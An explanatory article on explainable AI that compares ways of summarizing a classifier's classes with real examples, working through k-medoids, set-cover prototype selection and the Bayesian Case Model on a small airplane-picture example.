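# Summarizing a model's learned classes with prototypes and criticisms

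## What it means to summarize a class by examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as airplane, bird or truck. Engineers don't give it a definition of an airplane. They show it thousands of labeled pictures, and training adjusts its internal numbers until its labels mostly match the given ones. What it has learned about airplanes is stored in those numbers, often millions of them, which no one can read directly. Summarizing a class by examples is one way to address this problem. A selection method picks a few pictures that typify the class, and often a few more that the typical ones fail to represent, and a person studies those instead of the whole collection. The approach also works for loan applications and medical records. It belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand how such models behave.

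Suppose an airport wants to use a classifier to spot aircraft in camera footage, and an inspector must judge what it has learned to label "airplane" before approving it. She can learn from its accuracy how often it is right on a set of test pictures, but very little about which kinds of picture it gets right. There are also too many pictures for her to look through them all. Even CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of thumbnail photographs in ten classes, has 5,000 training images of airplanes. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, introduced their method by asking what a set of one billion images is like, and answered that a person needs to see both the majorities and the minorities. The problem is how to choose the pictures for an inspector who has time for only three or four.

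### Ten pictures of airplanes

Each of the methods below will run on the same example, which is small enough to check by hand and makes the methods easier to compare. In this example, the class "airplane" contains ten pictures: six airliners in flight (type A), three parked airliners (type B) and one toy plane on a white background (type C). Two pictures have similarity 1 if they are the same type and 0 otherwise.

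In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) ran MMD-critic, a method developed by Kim and colleagues, on the airplane pictures in CIFAR. The atypical pictures it selected showed planes with white backgrounds or unusual shapes. From this, they concluded that most planes in the dataset are in the sky and look like passenger aircraft.

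A *class* is the set of inputs that share a label. A *prototype* is a real example from the data that a method chooses to represent a class or part of one. Any picture of type A is an obvious candidate. A *criticism* is a real example that a method chooses because the prototypes represent it, or the region around it, badly. If the only prototype is an airliner in flight, the toy plane and any of the parked airliners qualify as criticisms.

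Bodria and colleagues also count the center of a group, or even a synthetic record, as a prototype. But there are practical reasons to use only real examples. The pixel-by-pixel average of ten airplane photographs is a gray blur. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) point out in *Natural Example-Based Explainability* that a generated picture may look implausible and brings in a second model to explain the first.

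The three types are *clusters*, groups of similar examples within a class that an algorithm can find from the data without anyone naming them in advance. A *subgroup* is a part of a class that people can name and care about, such as the images showing women in a class "doctor". It need not be a cluster. Suppose three of the ten planes carry the colors of one airline, two in flight and one parked. The inspector may well want to know how the classifier handles that airline's planes, but the similarity scores don't reflect which airline a plane belongs to, so a method that works from those scores can include one of the three only by luck.

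In practice the similarity scores have to come from somewhere. Comparing pixels works badly, because two photographs of the same airliner under a blue sky and a gray one differ almost everywhere. Many methods therefore compare *embeddings*. An embedding is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an input internally, and researchers often read it from the last layer before the output. A *kernel* is a function that turns two such lists, x and y, into a similarity score. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

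k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the lists. Identical examples score 1 and unrelated ones score near 0. The number σ is the *bandwidth*: it decides how far apart two examples may lie and still count as similar. For two pictures at a distance of 3, a bandwidth of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.01, and a bandwidth of 3 gives about 0.61. The same pair is unrelated under one setting and fairly alike under the other.

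The ten-image example avoids this difficulty by using similarity scores of exactly 1 and 0, as if someone had already found a bandwidth wide enough to count all the airliners in flight as alike and narrow enough to keep the parked ones apart. A much wider bandwidth would merge the ten pictures into a single group, and a much narrower one would put each picture in its own group. Real kernels also produce many values between 0 and 1, so real selections are messier, but the example's scores make the arithmetic easy. An airliner in flight has an average similarity of 0.6 to the ten pictures (counting itself), a parked airliner 0.3, and the toy plane 0.1. Where a method needs distances, the distance between two pictures is 1 minus their similarity.

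### Three things a summary can describe

A summary of the class "airplane" could describe the data whose true label is "airplane", the inputs that the model labels "airplane", or the model's internal representation of those inputs. The pictures may look much the same in all three cases, so the kinds of summary are easy to confuse.

The data with the true label are the pictures that human annotators labeled "airplane". A method can summarize these before any classifier exists, so Bodria and colleagues describe MMD-critic as a "before the model" method. Their CIFAR selection is decent evidence that planes on white backgrounds are unusual in the dataset, but in a caption they also infer that the sky background is important for the plane. If they mean that a classifier relies on the sky, the selection cannot establish it, because it was made without a classifier. Someone would have to test the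 classifier, for instance by pasting planes onto other backgrounds and checking whether the predicted label changes.

The inputs that the model labels "airplane", rightly or wrongly, are closer to what the inspector wants to know about. This collection leaves out the toy plane if the classifier labels it "bird" and includes a gull against a blue sky if the classifier labels it "airplane". The gull may be especially useful to her. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) follows this approach by defining a prototype as an example paired with the label that the classifier assigned to it.

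When a model's label differs from the dataset's, the model is not always wrong. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed five people each picture that ResNet-101, a widely used image classifier, had got wrong on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand categories. They asked whether the predicted label was relevant to the picture. When they counted a prediction as correct if at least four of the five people agreed, the error rate fell from 22.69% to 9.47%. The test could only lower the error rate, because nobody rechecked the pictures on which the model and the dataset agreed, and a label can be relevant without being the best one. Still, many pictures clearly deserve more than one label. Stock and Cisse mention that "wing" also fits a photograph labeled "airliner" in the dataset.

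The model's internal representation is a further step away from the data. Two classifiers can give all ten pictures the same label and still arrange them differently internally. One might place the parked airliners next to the flying ones because of the fuselage, while the other places them next to trucks because of the tarmac. A method can detect this difference if it measures distances between the classifier's own embeddings, but not if it measures distances between pixels. Methods can also use the internal structure of tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe methods that treat two examples as similar when the trees often sort them into the same final branch.

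It matters which model the embeddings come from. Kim and colleagues selected their ImageNet examples using embeddings from an existing network, and left kernels that depend on the model under evaluation to future work. Another network's embeddings capture similarity better than pixels do, but the result still summarizes the data rather than the model. Even embeddings from the model under evaluation leave some doubt, because the model computes its label from them in a further step. Poché and colleagues consider it an open question which space best reflects a model's inner workings.

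Some classifiers also have prototypes built in. ProtoPNet, for example, compares patches of a new picture with stored patches from the training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its label, so the examples are part of the decision. The inspector can't rely on this, because her classifier already exists and works in some other way.

### A whole class or a single prediction

People also use examples for the narrower purpose of explaining a single prediction. When the classifier labels a new photograph "airplane", a program can explain the label by showing the photograph's nearest neighbors, the training pictures most similar to it. Researchers call this a local explanation. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) notes that such explanations differ from one input to the next, and that a fixed set of typical examples avoids this. A photograph of a parked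 airliner brings up other parked airliners, and a photograph of a toy brings up toys, if there are any. After fifty such queries, the inspector still would not know that parked airliners make up three tenths of the class.

*ProToMEx* (2026) defines a global explanation as one that describes how the classifier behaves for an entire class, without reference to any one instance. Karolczak and Stefanowski observe that the same prototypes can provide both local and global explanations, because a program can show either the prototype nearest to one input or the whole small set as an approximation of the model's decision boundaries.

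The global use can be tested by giving every input the label of its most similar prototype and counting how often that label matches the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. This turns the set of prototypes into a simple classifier, called a nearest-prototype classifier, and its rate of agreement with the model is the summary's *fidelity*. The test needs prototypes from at least two classes, since with only airplane prototypes every input would be labeled an airplane. A computer performs the test with a precise similarity score, but a person looking at the same prototypes has to guess what counts as similar and may guess wrong.

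### Where the methods disagree

The oldest view is that a few central examples are enough to summarize a class. Some methods based on this view minimize the total distance between the examples and their nearest prototypes. Others follow a formulation by Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes. These methods draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and look for a small set of balls that covers the class while including few members of other classes.

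Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, argue that a prototype should come with the features that define it, because a good example need not match in every respect. For instance, someone who shares our taste in horror films is a useful guide to them, even if we disagree about cartoons. Kim and colleagues, in their work on MMD-critic, hold that people over-generalize from typical examples and need to see criticisms alongside them. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, attach a non-negative weight to each chosen example, so that a viewer can tell a picture that represents six others from one that represents only itself. Stock and Cisse want examples that represent a category as the model has captured it, so the choice depends partly on the model.

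Another view is that examples cannot explain a decision rule, however well a method chooses them. Poché and colleagues describe two red, round objects that a person may think are alike because of their color, while the model relies on their shape. The airliners in flight raise the same problem, since they all have a similar silhouette against the sky, with no ground visible. This view has some experimental support. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes a study in which people identified the decisive feature in a system's decision more easily from contrastive rules, which state the condition that made the difference, than from contrastive examples. That study concerned explanations of individual decisions, so it bears only indirectly on summaries of a class.

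Much of this disagreement concerns four questions. Do the chosen examples describe the model, or only its data? Do they mislead when a class has several clusters, for instance by showing an inspector two airliners in flight and no parked ones? What do they show about subgroups and outliers? *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that prototypes drawn mostly from a majority group may give people in a minority group little information. Finally, do the examples help people, for instance by letting the inspector predict what the classifier will do with the next picture after she has seen three or four?

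## The view that a few central examples are enough: k-medoids and set cover

An inspector with time for only three or four pictures could ask for the ones closest to the rest of the class. The best-known method for this is k-medoids, where k is the number of examples to choose. It is much older than explainable AI. Schubert and Rousseeuw (2020), in *Fast and Eager k-Medoids Clustering*, trace it to the early 1980s, when many clustering programs could handle only points with coordinates. Leonard Kaufman and Rousseeuw wanted a program that could group objects using only a table of dissimilarities, such as people's judgments of how different two things are. In 1987 they proposed the name *medoid* for the member of a group with the smallest total dissimilarity to the other members. Their program ran on an early IBM PC with no hard drive and could handle about 150 cases.

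### The case for medoids

The usual alternative to k-medoids is k-means, which represents each group by the average of its members. Defenders of k-medoids object that averaged photographs blur, and that for some data the average may not exist. *BanditPAM++* (Tiwari, Kang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of parse trees, which show the grammatical structure of a sentence. A medoid is always a real case, so the inspector can look at it and find out where it came from.

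K-medoids also accepts any measure of dissimilarity. Standard k-means uses squared straight-line distance because the average is then the best center and is easy to compute. K-medoids needs only a table of dissimilarities between pairs of points. The dissimilarity from x to y may differ from the one from y to x, and the direct dissimilarity between two points may be larger than the total through a third point. The inspector could fill the table with distances between her classifier's embeddings, or with her colleagues' dissimilarity ratings, and run the same algorithm on either.

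A single number then measures how much the summary loses. For examples x₁, …, xₙ and a set M of k medoids, it is

L(M) = Σⱼ min { d(m, xⱼ) : m in M }.

The method looks for the set of medoids with the smallest total distance from each example to its nearest medoid. R Documentation's *pam {cluster}* describes it as more robust than k-means because the distances are not squared. An odd picture at a distance of 10 adds 10 to the total rather than 100, so it has less influence on where a center is placed.

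In the ten-image example, pictures of the same type are at distance 0 and pictures of different types are at distance 1. If the only medoid is an airliner in flight, the three parked airliners and the toy plane are each at distance 1 from it, so the total distance is 4. The total would be 7 with a parked airliner as the only medoid and 9 with the toy plane. With two medoids, an airliner in flight and a parked one, only the toy plane is at distance 1 from its nearest medoid, so the total falls to 1. Adding the toy plane as a third medoid brings the total to 0.

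The total distance from examples to their nearest medoids never rises when k grows, so the inspector can't use it to decide when to stop. The R documentation suggests choosing k by the average silhouette, a score that is high when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the next nearest one. In the example, it is 0.8 for two medoids and 0.9 for three.

### How PAM finds the medoids

There are about 26 trillion ways to pick four pictures from the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10. Finding the best medoids is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Kaufman and Rousseeuw's algorithm, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), makes a careful first choice and then improves it.

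The first phase, BUILD, adds medoids one at a time. It starts with the example that has the smallest total distance to all the others. Each later step adds the example that most reduces the sum of distances from each example to its nearest medoid. In the ten-image example, BUILD picks an airliner in flight and then a parked one. The parked airliner lowers the sum by 3, the toy plane would lower it by 1, and a second airliner in flight would not lower it at all.

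The second phase, SWAP, evaluates all k(n − k) ways to replace one medoid with a non-medoid. It makes the swap that lowers the total dissimilarity most, and repeats this until no swap lowers it further. In the example, BUILD's choice is already the best, so SWAP makes no change. If the search had started from two airliners in flight, with a total dissimilarity of 4, swapping one of them for a parked airliner would have reduced it to 1.

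PAM can still miss the best set, because swapping two medoids at once may help when no single swap does. In theory, the total distance from points to their nearest medoids can approach five times the optimum. Schubert and Rousseeuw found much smaller gaps on 59 benchmark problems with known solutions. On a scale where 0% is the optimum and 100% is the average for randomly chosen medoids, PAM averaged 1.2%.

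A popular shortcut did far worse, averaging 55.9% on the same scale from random starting points. Like k-means, it alternates between assigning each example to its nearest medoid and picking a new medoid within each group. It can get stuck because each new medoid has to suit the whole of its current group. If it starts from two airliners in flight, the parked airliners and the toy plane are equally far from both, so it may assign them all to the first. That group then holds five airliners in flight, three parked ones and a toy, so its medoid is still an airliner in flight, and the search stops at a total distance of 4. Anyone who uses k-medoids software should check which algorithm it runs. python-kmedoids' *Fast k-medoids clustering in Python* warns about the alternating version.

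### Faster versions

BUILD and each round of SWAP take on the order of kn² steps. That is about 100 million steps for 5,000 airplanes and four medoids, which a modern computer can handle easily, but the method is impractical for a billion images.

Schubert and Rousseeuw removed the factor k from the running time of each round of SWAP. When a new example replaces a medoid, the effect on most other examples is the same whichever medoid it replaces, so the program can calculate that part once instead of k times. FastPAM1 does this and returns the same medoids as PAM. FasterPAM also makes each helpful swap as soon as it finds one, which can lead to slightly different medoids of about the same quality. On 1,600 leaf samples with 200 medoids, the SWAP phase fell from 151 seconds to 0.17 seconds. Much of that gain came from the large k, so it would be far smaller for an inspector who wants three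 or four pictures.

In *BanditPAM*, Tiwari and Mayclin (2020) reduced the computation's dependence on the number of examples, n, from n² to n log n. Their algorithm estimates each candidate's value from a random sample of distances, drops the clearly worse ones, and does further calculations only for the rest. With high probability it returns the same medoids as PAM, under assumptions about the data that Tiwari and Mayclin consider realistic. BanditPAM++ gets the same results by reusing distances from earlier steps, and it ran more than ten times as fast as BanditPAM on CIFAR-10.

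Other researchers have looked for the true optimum. In *Global Optimal K-Medoids Clustering of One Million Samples*, Ren, Hua and Cao (2022) got provably within 0.1% of it in under four hours, on datasets of up to a million examples. According to *EKM* (2024), the million-example result was for only three medoids and used about 6,000 processor cores. Three medoids would be enough for the inspector, but Tiwari and colleagues say the method works only with straight-line distance.

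PAM remains the standard starting point in 2026. *Consistency of Optimal Matching-based Clustering for Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2026) uses PAM's original swaps to group random sequences, and *MultiwayPAM* (2026) extends the swaps to tables of scores from language models used as judges.

### The same idea stated as similarity

Operations researchers study a related problem called facility location, in which a company must decide where to open k warehouses so that its customers are as close as possible to their nearest warehouse. K-medoids is the special case in which every customer's address is also a possible site, all sites cost the same and all customers order the same amount.

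Researchers who select prototypes often state the problem in terms of similarity. *ProtoBandit* (Roy Chaudhuri, Jawanpuria and Mishra, 2022) defines the similarity of two examples as C − d, where d is their distance and C is a constant at least as large as any distance. The score of a set of prototypes is the sum, over all examples, of the similarity to the nearest prototype. With n equally weighted examples, this sum equals nC − L(M), so the set with the highest total similarity also has the lowest total distance. In the ten-image example, C is 1, and the total similarity is 6 with one prototype, 9 with two and 10 with three.

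The three prototypes add 6, 3 and 1 to the total similarity. The similarity score always has diminishing returns like these, a property called submodularity. It guarantees that choosing greedily, as BUILD does, reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total similarity. A pair of prototypes can meet this bound and still be much worse than the best pair. The best pair in the example scores 9, so a pair that scores 6 meets the bound. Two airliners in flight score exactly 6, but they leave four times as much total distance as the best pair.

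Roy Chaudhuri and colleagues also let the prototypes come from a different collection than the one they represent. For instance, the inspector could summarize the airport's own footage with pictures from a well-documented archive. Their algorithm combines greedy selection with sampling, and the number of comparisons it needs does not depend on the size of the collection it summarizes.

### Set cover: prototypes with a radius and a price

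K-medoids selects prototypes for each class separately, so it can choose an airplane that looks a lot like a bird. The user also has to set the number of medoids for each class. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification* (2011), Bien and Tibshirani addressed both problems while still using real examples as prototypes and leaving the choice of distance open. They had described the method earlier, in *Classification by Set Cover* (2009), as a "prototype vector machine" for interpretation and classification. By 2011 their main aim was to give someone who saw only the prototypes a good sense of the labeled data.

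Each prototype covers the examples inside a ball of radius ε around it. To cover most of a class and little of the others with few balls, Bien and Tibshirani set up an integer program, an optimization problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

minimize Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ Σⱼ,ₗ αⱼ⁽ˡ⁾,

subject, for every example i, to

(number of prototypes of its own class that cover i) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ,

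(number of prototypes of other classes that cover i) ≤ ηᵢ.

Here αⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ is 1 if example j serves as a prototype for class l, and 0 otherwise. The first constraint forces ξᵢ up to 1 when no prototype of the right class covers example i. The second makes ηᵢ the number of prototypes of wrong classes that cover it. λ is the penalty for each prototype. Bien and Tibshirani show that the program splits into a separate problem for each class. In each of these problems, a prototype adds to the objective λ plus the number of examples from other classes inside its ball, and each example left uncovered adds 1.

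Suppose the radius is one half, no other class comes near the ten airplanes, and the penalty is 2 for each prototype and 1 for each uncovered picture. Selecting an airliner in flight adds a penalty of 2 but covers six pictures and so removes a penalty of 6. A parked airliner is also worth selecting because it covers three pictures. The toy plane covers only itself, so selecting it would add 2 and remove only 1. The best solution selects A and B and leaves C uncovered.

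| Prototypes | Total distance (k-medoids) | Total similarity (facility location) | Set-cover total at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| A, B | 1 | 9 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 10 | 0 + 6 = 6 |

The set-cover total has a minimum, which determines the number of prototypes once the user has chosen a radius and a penalty for each prototype. In the example, the number of uncovered pictures happens to equal the total distance. With real distances the two measures differ, because set cover counts a picture just outside a ball the same as one far away.

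### Solving the program and choosing the radius

Set cover is also NP-hard, and Bien and Tibshirani give two ways to approximate the answer. One allows the α's to be fractions, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then uses each fraction as the probability of including that prototype. It repeats the random draw several times and combines the results. The resulting total is at most the optimum times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the class size.

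They prefer a greedy method. At each step it adds the prototype with the largest value of

(examples newly covered) − (examples of other classes covered) − λ,

and it stops when no value is above zero. In the ten-image example the values are 4 for an airliner in flight, 1 for a parked airliner and −1 for the toy plane, so it stops after two. The greedy method needs less computation and gives the same answer every time. It also puts the prototypes in order, so a person with little time can look at the first few. Exact solutions may be more practical now than they were in 2011, since Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for such programs have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s.

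The radius matters as much as the bandwidth of a kernel. If the radius is tiny and the penalty per prototype is low, every example becomes a prototype. In the ten-image example, a single airplane covers all ten images if the radius is above 1. Bien and Tibshirani suggest choosing the radius by cross-validation, which means selecting prototypes from part of the labeled data at several radii and keeping the radius at which the nearest-prototype classifier makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. This is a sensible way to build a classifier, but it may be a poor way to choose pictures for a person, because accuracy can keep improving long after the set has become too large to look through.

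All the balls have the same radius. An earlier method by Carey Priebe and colleagues gives each ball its own radius, so that one large ball can cover a region containing only one class. Bien and Tibshirani chose a fixed radius because such a region may still contain a lot of variety that a person would want to see.

### What Bien and Tibshirani found

Their main test used 7,291 small images of handwritten digits from US mail for training and another 2,007 for testing. Their distance measure ignored differences such as stroke thickness and slant. The lowest error rate was 2.49%, with 3,372 prototypes, compared with 3.09% for a classifier that kept all 7,291 images. They picked the radius with the lowest test error, so 2.49% is somewhat optimistic, but a wide range of radii gave error rates comparable to keeping all the images.

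The number of prototypes in each class is more interesting for a summary. The method kept only 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1, but 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos. People write a 1 in much the same way, and the first prototype chosen, a 1, covered 986 of them, along with four images of other digits. With k-medoids, someone would have had to decide in advance to use few prototypes for 1 and many for 2.

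However, 3,372 prototypes are too many for a person to study. After the first 458, each of the remaining 2,914 covered only one new image, itself. Bien and Tibshirani had set the penalty for each added prototype so low that the method would add one to cover a single image, and the test error kept falling as they lowered the penalty. For readers, they showed the first 88 prototypes, each with the number of images it newly covered and the number it covered wrongly. Kim and colleagues later used handwritten digits to compare this method with MMD-critic.

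A second test showed that the method works without coordinates. Bien and Tibshirani compared 1,708 proteins by the short amino acid sequences the proteins had in common. Only 45 proteins belonged to the smaller of the two classes. The method's lowest error was 1.76%, the same as for a support vector machine, a standard and less transparent classifier. Reaching that error again took a large set of prototypes, about 870.

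On six smaller datasets, the sets of prototypes were often short enough to read. On a heart disease dataset, set cover used four prototypes and had an error of 13.3%, while k-medoids with the same distance used 20 and had an error of 24.4%. On a dataset of wines, k-medoids was more accurate, with an error of 1.7% against 6.8%, but it used 39 prototypes and set cover used 3. On a dataset of vowels, set cover kept all 352 training examples, so it did not shorten the data at all. The choice of distance had a large effect on accuracy, and changing it on a dataset of glass samples raised set cover's error from 36.6% to 47.9%.

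These results are good evidence that a few well-chosen examples can carry much of the information in a labeled dataset. They are weaker evidence that prototypes help people understand the data, which was Bien and Tibshirani's main aim, because the experiments didn't test people's understanding. The prototypes were also chosen using the true labels, so they describe the data rather than a classifier. Poché and colleagues observe that most prototype methods also choose examples without relying on a model.

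### What happens to the toy plane

K-medoids has no category for atypical examples. It assigns every picture to a medoid, however far away, and reports only the total distance. With two medoids, the toy plane falls in an airliner's group, and nothing in the output marks it as a poor fit. With three, the toy plane becomes a medoid itself, and the inspector sees it next to the two airliners with no sign that it represents one picture while the airliner in flight represents six. She could sort the pictures by distance to their nearest medoid to look for atypical ones, but she would have to choose the cutoff herself.

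Set cover does make that distinction, because ξᵢ = 1 marks each example that no prototype of its class covers. The inspector can use these examples as criticisms, though Bien and Tibshirani did not propose this use. The list depends heavily on λ, the penalty for each prototype. They generally set λ to 1/n, which is 0.1 for the ten airplanes. At that value, the penalty for adding the toy plane as a prototype is smaller than the penalty for leaving it uncovered, so it becomes a prototype and the list is empty. When λ is above 3, the list includes the parked airliners as well as the toy plane.

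An uncovered example may also be ordinary. Suppose the data include five gulls against a blue sky, labeled "bird", and all of them lie within the radius of every airliner in flight. With a penalty of 2 for each prototype and 1 for each bird it wrongly covers, an airliner in flight now adds a penalty of 7 but covers only six airplanes, so the method leaves the most common kind of airplane without a prototype. Whole groups of proteins likewise went without a prototype because too many proteins of the other class lay close by. An inspector therefore shouldn't assume that every uncovered picture is an oddity. She needs to check whether each one has few neighbors because it is rare, like the toy plane, or has neighbors from another class, like the airliners in flight, which a classifier could confuse with birds.

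## The view that a prototype needs its defining features: the Bayesian Case Model

With k-medoids or set cover, the inspector sees a photograph of an airliner in flight and has to work out why it is typical. The reason might be the blue background, the shape of the wings or the colors on the tail. She can't tell from the picture alone which of these features are common to the whole cluster and which belong only to this picture.

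Kim and colleagues presented the Bayesian Case Model (BCM) in 2014. The model divides a dataset into clusters, picks a prototype for each one and marks the features that define it. The set of marked features is the cluster's *subspace*. BCM learns the clusters, prototypes and subspaces together, without labels.

The idea comes from case-based reasoning, which *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes as solving a new problem with known solutions to similar past problems. Experienced firefighters, for example, often match a new fire to a typical case and do what worked before. But a past case is useful only to someone who knows which of its details matter. Older case-based systems needed a known solution for every past case and could not discover groups in the data. Standard clustering models can, but they describe the groups with probability distributions that even specialists may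 find hard to read.

Moghaddass and Rudin (2018) add in *Bayesian Patchworks* that methods such as set cover select a huge number of prototypes because they compare whole cases rather than just the important parts. Set cover's results on handwritten digits fit this argument, but it needed only a few prototypes on some smaller datasets.

### How the model generates an example

BCM is a generative model, meaning that it specifies a series of random steps that could have produced the data. The user sets the number of clusters and describes each example by a list of features, each with a limited number of possible values. The steps are:

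1. For each cluster, pick one example from the dataset as the prototype. Every example is equally likely.
2. For each feature in each cluster, decide at random whether it matters. The probability that it does is q.
3. For each feature in each cluster, draw the probabilities of its possible values. If the feature matters, most of the probability goes to the prototype's value.
4. For each example, draw mixture weights, which determine how much it takes from each cluster.
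5. For each feature of each example, pick a cluster according to the mixture weights, and then pick a value according to that cluster's probabilities.

An example can therefore combine parts of several prototypes. One person's film history might resemble a typical horror fan's in its horror films and a typical action fan's in its action films. The setting α controls how common such mixtures are. When α is small, nearly every example takes all its features from one cluster.

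The third step contains the copying rule, which connects a cluster to its prototype. Each possible value v of a feature gets the score

g(v) = λ(1 + c) if the feature matters and v is the prototype's value,

g(v) = λ otherwise.

The model then draws the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random probabilities that add up to 1. On average, each value's probability equals its share of the total score. The higher the scores, the less the probabilities vary around that average.

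Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and c to 50 in their experiments. Suppose the feature is the background of an airplane picture, which can be sky, tarmac or plain white, and the prototype has a sky background. If the background matters, sky scores 51 and the other two score 1 each, so the expected probability of sky is 51/53, or about 96%. If the background doesn't matter, all three score 1 and the expected probability of sky is 1/3. That 1/3 is an average, so the backgrounds in a particular cluster can still be mostly tarmac by chance.

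### Working backward from the data

In practice the examples are known, and the program infers the clusters, prototypes and subspaces by Gibbs sampling. It starts from an initial guess and revises one unknown at a time, holding the others fixed. Each revision is a random draw that gives higher probability to options that fit the data better. Kim and colleagues use a "collapsed" version, which averages over the mixture weights and the value probabilities mathematically, so it has fewer unknowns to sample.

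When the program reassigns a feature of an example to a cluster, it favors clusters that already contain many of the example's other features. It also favors clusters where the feature's value is common, or where the feature is important and the prototype has the same value. When it revises a prototype, it favors examples that agree with the rest of the cluster on the important features. When it revises a subspace, it compares how well the copying rule and arbitrary choice each explain the values in the cluster.

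The ten-image example shows how this last step works. Suppose someone has recorded each picture's background, whether it shows an airliner or a toy, and whether the plane carries the colors of the airline that interests the inspector. The program has put the six airliners in flight in one cluster, and the prototype is one of the four without those colors. All six pictures have a sky background. The probability of this is about 0.80 if the background matters and about 0.04 if it doesn't. Kim and colleagues set q to 0.8, so before the program processes the data, any feature is four times as likely to matter as not. The probability that the program marks the background as a defining feature is therefore about 99%.

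The airline's colors have only about a 20% probability of being marked, because four planes match the prototype and two don't, a split that would be very unlikely under the copying rule. The inspector would most likely see an airliner in flight with "sky" and "airliner" marked, and she would know not to draw conclusions from its colors.

The program would probably mark "airliner" for the parked planes too, because all three are airliners. A subspace lists the features that the members of a cluster share, even if other clusters have them too. If the toy plane is alone in its cluster, no other member differs from it, and the program marks each feature with a probability of about 90%. That subspace is based on a single picture, so it gives the inspector almost no information.

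### Faces, recipes and digits

Kim and colleagues first illustrated the model with 240 smiley faces that varied in color, shape, eyes and mouth. The faces formed three clusters, each with two defining features. BCM summarized the first cluster with one green, square face and a note that its color and shape were important. For the second, the important features were the color orange and the shape of the eyes.

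Kim and colleagues compared BCM's output with that of latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used model that finds topics in collections of documents. LDA describes each topic by a list of words and their probabilities. For the faces, it listed feature values, with probabilities such as 0.26, 0.23 and 0.12. The top two features for each cluster were the same as BCM's, but LDA provided no example face. Kim and colleagues had generated the faces using BCM's own random steps, so the test was easy for BCM. It is more useful for comparing the form of the two outputs than for judging how well the models find clusters.

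The recipes were real data from a computer cooking contest. For one cluster, BCM chose a "generic chili recipe" with ten ingredients as the prototype and marked beer, chili powder and tomato as its defining features. Someone who saw only the recipe might think salt and oil were just as characteristic. In an experiment, 24 people sorted new recipes more accurately with BCM's prototypes than with LDA's lists. They saw the prototypes without the marked features, however, so the result does not show whether marking them helps.

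With handwritten digits, each feature is a pixel, and a blank pixel can be as important as a dark one. The subspace for a 7 can include the empty area on the left where a 9 would have its loop. Early in sampling, the program mostly marked pixels near the borders, because almost every digit is blank there. Later it marked pixels that defined the prototype's digit. It also put many 5s and 3s in the same cluster, because they share many pixels.

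### Accuracy compared with a topic model

Kim and colleagues tested whether requiring prototypes to be real examples makes BCM less accurate. They ran BCM and LDA on handwritten digits, with ten clusters, and on online newsgroup messages, with four. They then trained a support vector machine to predict each example's true label from its mixture weights alone, so each digit was represented by ten numbers instead of 256 pixels.

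With 70 images of each digit, BCM had an accuracy of 0.77, while LDA had 0.76 on the full dataset. On the newsgroup messages, LDA reached 0.68 with the full dataset, which matched earlier published results. BCM was about as accurate as LDA, or more accurate, on samples of 100 to 450 messages per group. BCM therefore seems to provide prototypes and subspaces without being less accurate than LDA.

Neither BCM nor LDA is a strong classifier of digits, however. Set cover made far fewer errors in its own digit test, though it had the true labels. Half of the initial labels for BCM and LDA were wrong, so the other half were apparently right. An inspector with unlabeled pictures would not have that head start.

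BCM's prototypes also allow a more direct check, in which a program gives each prototype's true label to every example in its cluster and counts how many of those labels are correct. On the digits, about 70% were correct.

### When several clusterings fit equally well

On the newsgroup messages, this second measure of accuracy rose and fell repeatedly during sampling. A conference reviewer asked whether the program had failed to settle on an answer. Kim and colleagues replied that the data probably supported several good clusterings and that the sampler was moving between them, since it kept returning to the same highest accuracy. If they are right, BCM's summary is one of several that fit the data, and stopping the program at a different moment could produce different prototypes.

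A user may have good reason to prefer one clustering over another that fits the data just as well. An inspector who cares about airlines, for example, would want to group the planes by color rather than by background. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) lets users change the prototypes and subspaces themselves. Users can mark a feature as important or unimportant and say how confident they are. If they are very confident, the program fixes their choice. If they are only somewhat confident, it raises the prior probability that the feature matters and infers from the data whether it does. It then rearranges the clusters and reports any conflict between the data and the user's choice.

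In an experiment on BCM, 24 participants grouped simple shapes in eight datasets, each designed to have several equally likely clusterings. The participants first said how they wanted to group the shapes. They then rated BCM's clustering, edited it and rated the result. The ratings improved significantly for all eight datasets. This shows that people with no training in machine learning can steer the model by editing examples and features, though the improvement is not surprising, because BCM chose the first clustering without knowing what the participants wanted.

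### Limits of the model

The user has to choose the number of clusters beforehand, though Kim and colleagues say it would be easy to extend BCM to infer the number. The choice can make a large difference. When Moghaddass and Rudin later used BCM to predict heart disease, its accuracy fell from 80% with four clusters to 63% with eight, at the same small value of α.

BCM also needs features with a limited number of values. For the digits, Kim and colleagues reduced 256 shades of gray to seven. They suggest handling continuous features by counting two values as a match when they are close enough, but someone then has to choose the threshold, as with the bandwidth of a kernel. Photographs are harder to handle. The inspector could run BCM on embeddings, but she would learn little from being told that the 212th number in an embedding is important. To get a readable subspace, someone has to describe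 the photographs by features that people understand.

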